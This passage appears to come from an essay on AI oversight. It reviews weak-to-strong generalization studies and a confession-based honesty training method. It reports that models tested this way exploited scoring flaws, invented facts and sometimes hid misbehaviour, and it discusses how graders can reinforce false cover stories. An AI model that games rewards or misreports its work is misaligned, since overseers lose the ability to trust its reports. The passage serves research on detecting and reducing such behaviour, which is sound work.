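When trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks, though GPT-2 had been released four years earlier. Adding a loss term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels raised this to nearly 80%. These results support Christiano's hope that a strong model will report what it knows instead of copying its teacher.

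The results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, where training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. A supervisor would train on this kind of data. The test is slightly odd, though, because a model that copies its teacher's preferences may be correct if she wants something different, whereas copying her mistakes about what the beam will do to the shielding is always wrong.

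Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why future models might do worse. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to imitate, but human mistakes may be easy because language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing. The paper's tasks also involved knowledge that people had written down, which a model may report more readily than things no person knows.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) analyzed the effect mathematically in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For squared error, and under assumptions that include the strong model being able to represent the truth, the strong model's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the strong model's error is at most 0.06. The strong model improves on the teacher only by failing to copy her mistakes. Training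 a capable supervisor for longer on the judge's verdicts, or on more of them, could therefore make it worse if it learns to fit her mistakes more closely.

### A separate reward for an honest report

Another approach is to reward the honest report separately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI train a model to follow its main answer with a "confession" describing how well it complied with its instructions, including where it cut corners or guessed. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the answer's reward. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps whatever it gained by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

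This removes an obvious reason to lie. If the model lost its task reward by admitting a fault, training would favour hiding faults the judge was unlikely to find. A supervisor's answers can't be kept so separate from the acting model's reward, because they have to affect it to be useful. Training would have to keep that reward from influencing the supervisor, which takes some care when the supervisor and the acting model share a network.

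The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing facts and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it doesn't show what share of its misbehaviour the model confessed. The model often confessed when its main answer was dishonest, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

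The method still needs a grader to decide whether a confession is honest, and the researchers used a language model. They assume that the easiest way to earn the reward is to admit faults instead of inventing a convincing cover story. This is close to Christiano's argument from lower loss, but it relies on honesty being easier as well as better rewarded. The assumption is most plausible for blatant misbehaviour, where the grader can see the evidence and a cover story takes effort. If the grader reliably accepts some false confessions, training will reinforce them, just as it reinforces answers that the judge wrongly prefers.

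Confessions also concern what the model has just done, which it may be able to check against its own reasoning, whereas a supervisor has to predict what a machine will do. Developers could still ask the supervisor for a second report with each forecast, saying where it expects the judge to disagree with the evidence. They could send those questions for slow review, or test them if that is safe, and reward the second report according to what they find. On the 40 long calculations, this would direct the most careful checking to the questions the judge usually gets wrong.
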